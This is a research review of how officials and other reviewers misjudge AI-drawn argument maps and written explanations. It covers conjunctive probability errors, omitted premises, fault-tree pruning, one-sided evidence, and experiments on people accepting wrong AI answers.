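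The probabilities on that map may impress an official in the way Eriksson's equation impressed people outside the sciences. Unlike the equation, they could be informative, but an official who doesn't know where they came from can hardly tell whether they are. Expertise might protect her, as it did in the studies of neuroscience, but it would probably have to be the right kind. She could know a lot about training compute without knowing what it means for four boxes to share one arrow.

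A map may also contain more reasons than a reviewer needs. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites findings that people prefer explanations that are longer, include more causal factors, or add a label that explains nothing. An AI can easily supply all of these in extra boxes, but it can also supply them in extra paragraphs, so their appeal isn't unique to maps.

Novelty might also matter. Michael and colleagues suggest that people rely more on ease of processing when they can compare several versions. A mapped recommendation could therefore stand out beside an unmapped one, but lose that advantage once every recommendation has a map.

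None of these experiments varied the structure of an argument or asked readers how much care had gone into it, so they are only indirect evidence about the claim that reviewers read structure as a sign of care. They do count against a strong version of that claim, because colored type, brain pictures and charts had little or no effect on belief in the larger or more recent studies, and the effects that lasted came from added words and repetition. The best reply to this evidence is that arrows show how the reasons fit together, so they are more like added words than like a picture of a brain.

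A map's appearance probably does more to raise a reviewer's opinion of the explanation and her sense of having understood it than to increase her willingness to accept the advice.

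## How doubt in single premises adds up, and why readers lose track of it

An official who checks the licensing map box by box may find nothing to object to. Even its least certain premise, that firms will not move their training abroad, has a probability of 0.55, so each premise is more likely true than false. The four probabilities average 0.80. But the advice depends on all four premises being true, and the chance of that may be well under 0.5.

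### The chance that all the premises hold

If the premises are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them hold is the product of their probabilities:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.376

Premises about a single policy are seldom independent, but all four together still can't be more probable than the least probable one. Firms stay in 55 of 100 equally likely futures, so all four premises can hold in at most 55.

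For the lower limit, count the failures. The premises fail in 10, 5, 20 and 45 futures respectively. Those failures spoil the most futures when no two of them coincide, and even then they spoil only 80. At least 20 futures remain in which everything holds. In general, for premises with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

- Upper bound: the smallest of p₁ to pₙ.
- Lower bound: 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)], or zero if that is negative.

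The probability that all the licensing premises hold is therefore between 0.20 and 0.55. It is 0.55 if the other premises fail only in futures where firms leave, and 0.20 if no two premises ever fail together.

The product is also exact, even if the premises aren't independent, when each number is the probability of its premise given that the earlier ones are true. The last box would then give the chance that firms stay, assuming that compute tracks danger, that the ministry can measure it, and that licenses hold back releases. The map doesn't show whether the AI meant its 0.55 this way, which affects the result. A license that works gives firms more reason to leave. If their chance of staying is only 0.45 once the other three premises hold, the probability of all four drops to 0.31. If neighboring countries instead copy the license because it works, and the chance of staying rises to 0.75,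 the probability of all four is 0.51.

The more premises an argument has, the more probable each one must be for all of them to be likely to hold. The table gives the chance that all the premises hold if they are independent and equally probable.

| Number of premises | Each at 0.90 | Each at 0.95 | Each at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

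### From the premises to the conclusion

The figure of 0.376 is the probability of the premises, and the advice could be right even if one of them is false. Licensing would tell the ministry who is training large models, for example, which might be worth having even if some firms left. The full formula has a term for this case:

P(advice is right) = P(right if all premises hold) × P(all hold) + P(right if any premise fails) × P(any fails)

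Suppose the advice is right with probability 0.90 if all four premises hold and 0.30 if any fails. Then the overall probability that it is right is 0.90 × 0.376 + 0.30 × 0.624, or about 0.53. If the 0.30 were 0.05, the result would be about 0.37. So to calculate this probability, the official also needs a rough estimate of how likely licensing is to be right if a premise fails, and the licensing map has no box for that.

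Independent reasons have the opposite effect, because each additional one can only add support. Suppose each of the four statements were a separate reason, enough by itself to justify licensing. The advice would then be unsupported only if all four were false, which has a probability of 0.00045 if they are independent. The same four numbers would give 0.376 under a shared arrow and more than 0.999 under separate arrows, so the result can depend heavily on a drawing convention like the separate arrows in *GRAPHIONALE*.

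Few reasons are sufficient alone, but weaker ones can add up. If an official puts the probability that the advice is right at 0.50, a piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the advice is right as if it is wrong should raise it to 0.67. A second, unrelated piece of the same strength should raise it to 0.80. If both pieces come from the same consultant's report, the second adds little or nothing, though a map may show them as two boxes with two arrows.

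### Experiments on combined probabilities

People tend to judge combinations as if they were about as probable as their parts. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between gambles. Most people preferred betting on seven red draws in a row, with replacement, from a bag with 90 percent red marbles (a 0.48 chance) to betting on one red draw from a bag with 50 percent red (a 0.50 chance). They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws, with replacement, from a bag with 10 percent red (a 0.52 chance).

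Since the gambles differed by only two percentage points, these choices show the direction of the error but little about its size. A common explanation, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977) review in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, is that people start from a number in front of them, such as the 90 percent, and adjust it too little. If so, readers of a map with a high number in nearly every box would overestimate the chance that all its premises are true. But the error may have more than one cause. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unlinked ones, and concluded that people use different strategies.

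Knowing more about each part does not seem to eliminate the error. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) reports an experiment in which more experience with the single events made people's estimates follow the true combined probabilities more closely, but the estimates were still too high. An official could study all four licensing premises carefully and still overestimate the probability that all four are true.

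### Treating a probable step as certain

Many arguments also pass through intermediate conclusions. A doctor taps a patient's chest, infers the condition of the lungs from the sound, and then infers a disease from that condition. Doubt about the first inference ought to carry over into the second. Slovic and colleagues report that people's final probabilities in experiments on such tasks were consistently too extreme. They attribute this to a "best-guess" strategy, in which people settle on the likeliest answer at one step and then reason as if it were certain. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) examined this idea in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*.

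Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, varied the number of steps in an inference. They gave 18 enlisted soldiers 24 problems about identifying an enemy division as air, armor or mechanized. The soldiers either had information about the division itself or had to reason from a battalion to the division, or from a company to a battalion to the division. The researchers supplied the probabilities linking each level to the next. The more intermediate steps there were, the more the soldiers' answers overshot the correct probabilities.

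More recent experiments isolate the mistake. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) illustrates it with a furry animal, seen at a distance, that is 70 percent likely to be a rabbit and otherwise a skunk. If 80 percent of rabbits hop and 2 percent of skunks do, the chance that this animal hops is about 57 percent. Someone who treats it as certainly a rabbit will say 80 percent.

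In one of their experiments, people read that a lake had a 65 percent chance of containing one species of snail and a 35 percent chance of containing another. They then estimated the chance that the lake had a growth of bacteria. Saying that the less likely snail "usually" came with bacteria, rather than "occasionally", should have raised the estimates, but the average went from 66 to 61 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. The same people had just put the chance of that snail at about 35 percent, so they had registered the doubt but did not use it.

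The researchers then repeated the experiment, adding "about 20% of the time" after "occasionally" and "about 80% of the time" after "usually". This time the average rose by 14 points, from 34 to 48 percent. By the rules of probability it should have risen by 21 points, so people made roughly two thirds of the correct adjustment. These averages cover only participants who consistently rated the first snail as more likely, but the pattern was similar when the researchers included the others. *Belief digitization*, by Johnson, Merchant and Keil, reports eight studies in which people treated uncertain information as either true or false when they reasoned from it.

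So a map with numbers could help, provided it includes every number used in the calculation. The licensing map gives a probability for each premise but no number for how good licensing would be if a premise failed. The official is therefore in much the same position as the people in the first snail experiment, who had numbers for the snails but only words for what followed from them.

People can also understate what evidence supports. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin had twenty students assess the evidence in twelve invented criminal cases. For each case, the students judged all the evidence at once, then each main witness's testimony, and then the probability of every step in the reasoning from testimony to guilt. The researchers used mathematics to combine the detailed judgments. The single judgment and the combined witness-by-witness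 judgments favored the same side in only 132 of 240 comparisons. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the typical single judgment was that the evidence was twice as probable if the defendant was guilty as if not. By the step-by-step numbers, it was ten times as probable. Judged against their own detailed assessments, the students were therefore drawing too little from the evidence as a whole.

The students in Schum and Martin's study also gave less weight to testimony that was more steps away from the question of guilt, so they took some account of a chain's length. Because the cases had no correct answers, Schum and Martin could test only whether each student was consistent. Their results are compatible with Johnson and Halpin's if people lose information when they combine many separate items, but lose track of doubt when they reason along a single chain. Readers might then underrate a broad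 argument map with many independent reasons and overrate a deep one.

### Intermediate boxes on a map

Suppose the AI redraws the licensing argument with two intermediate conclusions. The first two premises support "The ministry can identify dangerous training runs", which has a probability of 0.855 if the premises are independent. That conclusion and the premise about tests support "No dangerous model from a licensed firm comes out untested", which then has a probability of 0.684. This second conclusion and the premise that firms will stay support the advice.

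An official reading upward checks the lower boxes, finds them plausible, and accepts the second intermediate conclusion. If she then treats it as settled, her only remaining doubt is whether firms will stay, and she will put the chance that the argument holds at 0.55 instead of 0.376. Each intermediate conclusion gives her a natural place to stop and mark a step as done. It is also a complete sentence in its own box, so it may look just like an established premise.

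No published experiment appears to have tested whether this happens with argument maps. The soldiers worked from a test booklet, and Schum and Martin's students worked from written transcripts. Neither experiment compared a diagram with prose. A map could even reduce the error, because the doubtful premises stay in view below the intermediate conclusion.

A fairly simple test would have reviewers read the same statements as prose, as a flat map like the original, or as a map with intermediate boxes, then estimate the probability that each premise is true and the probability that all of them are. A reviewer who gives all the premises together a higher probability than the least likely one has made a mistake, whatever she thinks about how the premises are related. The experimenters could compare how often this happened in each format without knowing whether the advice was right.

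Software could also do the combining. Johnson and Halpin tried this with intelligence officers, who received 50 messages about a foreign unit on maneuvers and estimated whether it would attack, defend or withdraw. Some officers judged only what each message implied about the unit's posture, and a computer used their judgments to calculate the probability of each outcome. These officers gave a higher probability to what the unit eventually did, and identified it earlier, than officers without the system. However, the researchers had supplied the probabilities for the intermediate steps, which may explain some of the gain.

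### When multiplying makes a claim look too improbable

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, criticizes dividing an event into stages, giving each a probability and multiplying them. His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50 percent chance, which made Trump's chance of winning about 2 percent. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

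Yudkowsky finds three faults in such calculations. People estimate the later stages without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, although a candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so with enough stages they can make almost anything look improbable. To match the markets, a forecaster would have had to assign roughly 90 and 80 percent to the last two stages, which would have sounded overconfident at the time.

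One famous miss can't show how often the method fails. Kaufman (2016) makes this point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, where he responds to Yudkowsky's criticism of Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman had estimated each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages had gone well, and he left out other routes because he thought them very unlikely. He argues that listing the steps guards against overoptimistic plans, and that businesses successfully use the method to predict how many potential customers will complete each step towards a purchase. But a business can base its predictions on how many people completed each step last month, while a ministry has no such counts for a new licensing law. Kaufman also concedes that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully adjust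 one's expectations for the next stage. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further and argues that the method systematically gives answers that are too low.

The size of the error depends partly on how finely someone divides the argument. If the chance that firms will stay is 0.55, and an opponent of licensing splits that premise into five equally probable steps, each step needs a probability of about 0.89, given that the earlier ones hold. A cautious official who writes 0.80 for each will get 0.33 for the whole premise. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that splitting can also make an estimate too high when any one of several routes would be enough. Ten independent routes at 0.10 each give a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If the true figure for each is 0.02, the chance is 18 percent.

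Teaching reviewers to multiply could therefore replace one mistake with another. *Multiple stage fallacy*, another account of Yudkowsky's argument, warns that such calculations may especially persuade people who have read about errors in combining probabilities. An official can partly protect herself by estimating the chance that the whole argument holds before she multiplies. If her estimate is 0.60 and the product is 0.376, she should check whether she overlooked a doubtful premise or whether the AI estimated the chance that firms would stay without assuming that the license worked.

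## What reviewers miss when the map leaves something out

An official can check every box on the licensing map, combine the probabilities correctly, and still go wrong because the map leaves something out. It may lack a co-premise, which is an unstated assumption that an inference on the map needs, or a consideration, which is a relevant reason, drawback, objection or alternative. She can search for missing co-premises methodically by comparing the words in the boxes, but there is no comparable method for finding missing considerations.

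### What a rule can find and what it can't

Teachers of argument mapping use two rules to find unstated co-premises. The first is that every key term in a conclusion must appear in at least one of its premises. They call it the rabbit rule, because nobody can pull a rabbit out of a hat that had no rabbit in it. The second is that every key term in a premise must appear again, in the conclusion or in another premise of the same reason.

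The licensing map breaks both. Its conclusion is that the ministry should license large training runs, but none of its four premises is about what anyone should do. The inference needs another premise, such as "The ministry should keep dangerous models off the market". Most officials would accept that premise at once, but one who worries more about falling behind foreign developers might not.

The second rule helps find a less obvious missing premise. "Tests" appears only in the premise about holding back releases, and "dangerous capabilities" only in the premise about compute. One premise that would connect them is "The tests will reveal dangerous capabilities". Licensing would achieve little if that were false. The official can find this premise just by matching words, but she needs to know something about AI to decide whether it is true.

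Neither rule would lead her to ask whether the licensing office can hire enough qualified staff, since no box mentions staff. Suppose the chance that it can is 0.70. If this is independent of the other premises, the probability that the whole case holds falls from 0.376 to 0.376 × 0.70, or about 0.26. Before multiplying, she should check whether the AI's 0.80 for licenses holding back releases already allowed for an understaffed office. If it did, multiplying would count the same doubt twice.

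The case fails without staffing, so the official can add it as a missing co-premise, in a fifth box under the bracket. But she has to think of it herself, because nothing on the map points to it. A rule based only on boxes and links must give the same result for identical maps, whatever the world is like. If two ministries received identical maps, both maps would pass or both would fail, even if one ministry had a queue of qualified applicants and the other couldn't fill a single post.

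Some missing considerations can't become co-premises. Suppose that just requiring firms to report large training runs would bring most of the benefit of licensing at a tenth of the cost. All four premises could then be certain and licensing could still be the wrong choice. In the earlier calculation, the advice had a 0.90 chance of being right if all the premises held and 0.30 if any failed, for an overall chance of 0.53. If the cheaper alternative lowers the 0.90 to 0.60, the overall chance drops to 0.41, although the map hasn't changed.

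### Whether readers notice a missing step

The rules only help people who apply them, and *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how often people notice a missing step without them. Each of 800 American crowd workers saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Some chains of reasoning had no planted error. In each of the others, the researchers had deleted a step that the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap, reversed a step so that it contradicted the rest, or inserted a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

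Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Chain of reasoning | Share of readers who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
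| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About six in ten readers missed the omissions. If errors reported in clean chains are counted as false alarms, d' is about 0.75 for omissions, compared with 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for inventions. So readers could tell chains with a missing step from clean ones, but only about half as well as they could spot the other errors.

Readers who missed an error of any type agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as readers of clean chains did. Those who reported an error gave much lower ratings, averaging 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust. These ratings don't show that noticing an error caused the distrust, because readers who disliked a verdict probably looked harder for something wrong. Only 4 percent of readers reported an error in a clean chain when the verdict matched the label in the collection of moral scenarios that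 Park and colleagues used, but 27 percent did when it contradicted the label. For chains with an omission, the figures were 31 and 48 percent. An official who already favors licensing may therefore be less likely to notice that nobody has vouched for the tests.

Tone also affected how often readers reported errors. They reported errors in 50.4 percent of the chains reworded with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0 percent of the neutral chains, and 40.5 percent of those reworded with phrases such as "clearly" and "without doubt". Agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages are low enough that they must include chains without errors, so part of the drop may be in false alarms. Boxes on an argument map tend to hold short, flat statements such as "The ministry can measure compute", which are closer to the confident wording than the hedged. A probability next to the statement might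 work as a hedge, but the experiment did not include numbers.

These were chains of text about everyday moral scenes, which limits how far the results apply to policy maps. The omissions were missing steps in an inference, so the results concern missing co-premises and are little evidence about missing considerations. Participants had the picture in front of them and could often supply the step themselves. As Park and colleagues point out, some may have seen the gap and thought the step too obvious to mention. Participants also had to say whether there was an error, a question a busy reviewer may never ask herself. Drawing the steps as boxes might make a gap easier to see, and experiments with graph interfaces have begun to test this. Omissions still seem likely to be harder to catch in policy maps than contradictions or invented details, because there is nothing on the page for the reader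 to point at.

AI checkers had the same trouble. Six models that can read both images and text found 30 to 68 percent of the omissions, but 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions. The wording of the request made a large difference. When the researchers asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the checker caught 31 percent of the omissions and wrongly objected to 20 percent of the clean chains. When they defined the three types of error, it caught 79 percent with no increase in false alarms. When they told it to look for a missing premise, it caught 90 percent but objected to half of the clean chains. An official could use a checker to find many missing co-premises, but she might stop reading its warnings if half of the good inferences set them off.

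### "All other problems"

An official could insist that every map include a box reading "Nothing else counts decisively against this advice". That would make the inference tighter, but to judge whether that claim is true, she would have to estimate how much the map has left out. Psychologists have used an engineering diagram called a fault tree to study how well people make this kind of estimate.

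A fault tree sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. The licensing map is nearly a fault tree, because each co-premise corresponds to one way the case could fail, such as firms leaving or the ministry being unable to measure compute. It has four such branches but no branch for any other way the case could fail.

The classic experiment comes from Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012). *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), a chapter by the same researchers on how people perceive risk, summarizes it. Students looked at a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". For every 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, the students estimated how many were due to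 each branch.

Two other groups saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". If the groups had allowed for the missing branches, they would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the comparison with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

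| Group and pruned branches | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" on the pruned tree | "All other" if readers had allowed fully for the pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students assigned most of the missing causes' share of failures to the causes still listed. Those who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26 percent of failures, while those who saw the first pruned tree blamed it for 43 percent. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged that cars fail to start less often. By analogy, a map that omits ways for a policy to fail could make failure seem less likely and make the listed problems look like the main ones.

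Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the pruning as the students. That seems a little harsh, since on the same pruned tree the students moved about 16 percent of the missing share into "all other problems" and the mechanics about 41 percent. The groups of mechanics were small, with 13 seeing the full tree and 16 the pruned one, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who know more about the subject are less biased, though they still don't adjust completely. An official who has run a licensing office would probably do better with the licensing map than one who hasn't, but she might still miss something.

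The "correct" figures in the table are estimates from people who saw the full tree, since nobody counted real breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depend on which branches they see, but not which tree produced more accurate estimates. The full tree may have led people to overestimate rare causes such as mischief.

### Why people underestimate what isn't listed

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the low estimates of "all other problems": availability, ambiguity and credibility. The availability explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a pruned cause may not come to mind at all. The ambiguity explanation is that someone who thinks of a pruned cause, such as a faulty starter motor, might count it under "battery" if there is no better branch for it.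 The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately observed which causes people could come up with.

The three explanations call for different remedies. If availability causes the error, the official should try to list further problems before she judges the advice. This seems to help. In a 1988 replication with managers, Dubé-Rioux and Russo found that generating further causes reduced the error. If the labels cause it, the AI needs to word its boxes more precisely. And if people trust the person who drew the diagram, their estimates may be reasonable, provided that person knows the subject and has no reason to hide anything. With an AI's map, the official would need to know how often that AI leaves out something important.

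A broader theory predicts the same error. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(H) is the support for a hypothesis and s(A) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of the hypothesis is:

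P(H rather than A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Replacing a general description with a list of the specific possibilities it covers is called unpacking, and it usually increases support. Suppose the official's support for "licensing will work" is 6 and her support for "licensing will fail" is 4, so she puts the chance of success at 6/10, or 60 percent. Someone then unpacks failure into three boxes on the map, "firms will leave", "the tests will miss dangers" and "the office won't find staff", and their combined support is 6. The new boxes lower her estimate of success to 6/12, or 50 percent, though she has learned no new facts.

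Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on doctors and medical students in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They told 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. Doctors with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis got 31 percent on the short list and 16 percent on the long one. Appendicitis is a well-known cause of such pain, so even the doctors who had thought of it may have given it too little weight when it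 wasn't listed separately.

A second experiment suggests that forgetting isn't the whole explanation. The researchers described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to judge the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later but within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer than that. The average probabilities were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent, which add up to 164 rather than 100. Nobody could have forgotten that a patient might live longer or die sooner, so the physicians apparently gave extra weight to the outcome named in their question. When another group of medical students judged only whether the patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99 percent, as the theory predicts for a pair of opposites.

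Unpacking also changed what medical students would do. The researchers told 148 of them about a woman with a fever and a headache who was taking steroids for lupus, an autoimmune disease. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 percent recommended a brain scan. When it also listed four more serious possibilities, 32 percent did. The students may have taken the longer list as a hint. Redelmeier and colleagues argue that hints can't fully account for their results, partly because the physicians in the heart attack experiment knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. That argument doesn't apply to the brain scan experiment, where both groups faced the same decision after reading different lists.

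Listing possibilities can also make people worry less about a risk. Sloman and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people may judge a category by the listed examples instead of the ones they would have thought of themselves. If so, a box labeled "Other problems, such as a flood at the licensing office" could worry an official less than one labeled just "Other problems".

### Hearing only one side

A reviewer may know that a map gives only the case for the advice. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether knowing that a side is missing is enough for people to correct for it. In their first experiment, 137 students read about six legal disputes and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. All read a neutral summary of the facts. Some also read both sides' arguments, as the jurors had. Others read one side's arguments or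 none, and the instructions told them repeatedly that the jurors had seen both. The arguments added no facts to the summary and were easy to predict from it.

Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Students who read both predicted 11.3. The bias was larger in a third experiment, in which 203 students watched actors argue two of the cases on video. They predicted an average of 12.6 votes after only the plaintiff's speech, 7.7 after only the defendant's and 9.9 after both.

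The students also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained the true number of votes. In the first experiment, students who had read only one side gave narrower ranges than students who had read both (10.4 votes on average against 11.1), though they had less information and should have been less sure. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends on how consistent the available information is, and one side's arguments are more consistent than two opposing cases. The difference in confidence was small, but the video experiment reproduced it. Despite this confidence, the one-sided predictions were not more accurate. In the first experiment, those based on the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate than predictions based on both sides, and those based on the defendant's were about as accurate.

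The bias was greatest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. A ministry asking for advice may well be in that position, since it needs advice less when the answer is obvious. The students were predicting votes, though, and had no decision of their own to make.

In the last experiment, Brenner and colleagues tried a simple remedy. Before predicting the vote, half of the 149 students rated whether the other side's arguments were likely to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The average gap between predictions based on the plaintiff's case and those based on the defendant's shrank from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students expected the other side to be only slightly weaker. So they could judge the missing arguments fairly sensibly when asked, but didn't do so unprompted. Asking reviewers for missing reasons might work the same way.

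But the question named the missing side, and the students already had the facts they needed to guess its arguments. An official looking at the licensing map might easily imagine what a firm that opposes licensing would argue. She is less likely to think of the staffing problem, because it may not be part of any side's argument.

Having the AI put some objections on the map may not make it safer, because evidence against a position can make people more confident in it. *When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) describes this effect in examining how people's confidence changes after they hear two sides of a dispute. A feeble objection could raise confidence by suggesting that opponents have nothing better to offer. If the only objection on a licensing map were that firms dislike paperwork, the official might end up more confident than if the map had no objections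 at all.

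## Whether written explanations make people accept wrong AI advice

Most AI advice comes with reasons written in prose, so the effect of a map should be compared with that of a written explanation. If written explanations already make people accept more wrong advice, a map with the same effect adds no illusory rigor of its own. The experiments on written explanations mostly compare them with advice given without an explanation, so they change both the content a reviewer sees and its form.

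### Reviews and logic questions

Early studies often found that people made better decisions when AI advice came with an explanation. But in many of these studies the AI was far more accurate than the participants, who would have improved just by agreeing with it more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by choosing questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions of the kind used for admission to American law schools. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions.

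Participants who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted phrases for the reviews and a sentence or two of argument for the logic questions. The written arguments are closer to the prose that comes with AI advice today. The researchers condensed the arguments for correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone.

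On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly canceled out, so overall accuracy was no better than with the confidence score alone. But on the book reviews, explanations made people about 5 percent more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

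The researchers also tried adding the case for the AI's second choice when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Five ways to present a science answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati ran a similar test with language models, on problems that most participants could not solve themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each of five groups, with 25 people in each, saw the answers in a different form:

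- the answer only;
- the answer with the model's raw reasoning, the text it generated before answering;
- the answer with a summary of that reasoning;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, up to 250 words on why it is correct;
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, up to 250 words on why it might be correct and as many on why it might not.

The table shows the paper's acceptance rates and false trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong), plus d' and c calculated from the acceptance rates.

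| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

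Palod and colleagues conclude that raw reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their data only partly support this. The one-sided explanation made people more inclined to accept answers, but it raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by only about 4, so people also got better at telling them apart (d' rose). (Another table in the paper puts acceptance of right answers slightly higher, at 60.9 percent without an explanation and 75.0 percent with a one-sided one.) Raw reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged and had the highest d'. People given the summary or the two-sided explanation accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

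The answer-only group had the highest false trust, although Palod and colleagues also say that raw reasoning and one-sided explanations increased false trust over the baseline. They attribute the answer-only result to participants knowing too little to judge a bare answer. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave participants some basis for judging the answer.

The experiment is too small to show whether written explanations make people accept wrong answers. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, even if every judgment is treated as independent. All the differences in acceptance of wrong answers fall within that margin, including the 11 points between one-sided and two-sided explanations. The differences in d' are uncertain by about 0.5, which is more than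 any gap in the table. Researchers would need roughly 180 people in each group to detect a drop of 7 points, the apparent benefit of two-sided explanations over bare answers. The clearest effect is that raw reasoning and one-sided explanations increased acceptance of right answers, but it is only just outside the margin of error.

Participants' opinions of the explanations are more worrying. They said that 83 percent of the one-sided explanations had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written those explanations afterwards. They said the same of only 56.5 percent of the raw reasoning. When people found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly, compared with 36 percent and 67 percent when they didn't. Feeling that they understood therefore went with more acceptance but not with better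 judgment, though some people may have called an explanation helpful because they had already decided to agree with the AI.

It is also unclear why two-sided explanations would work. The model that wrote them had to argue both sides without being told whether the answer was right. In the paper's example, the answer to a calculus problem is correct, and the case against it mostly lists possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong. Readers might benefit from the content of such objections, or just from a reminder that the answer could be wrong, which a one-line warning would also provide. An argument map can include objections too, but one small objection box beside four supporting ones is very different from a case against the advice that is as long as the case for it.

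### Screening proposals and diagnosing skin conditions

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that is closer to a ministry's work than exam problems are. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. In the experiment, 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 proposals should advance. According to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were not. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and the rest saw the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale.

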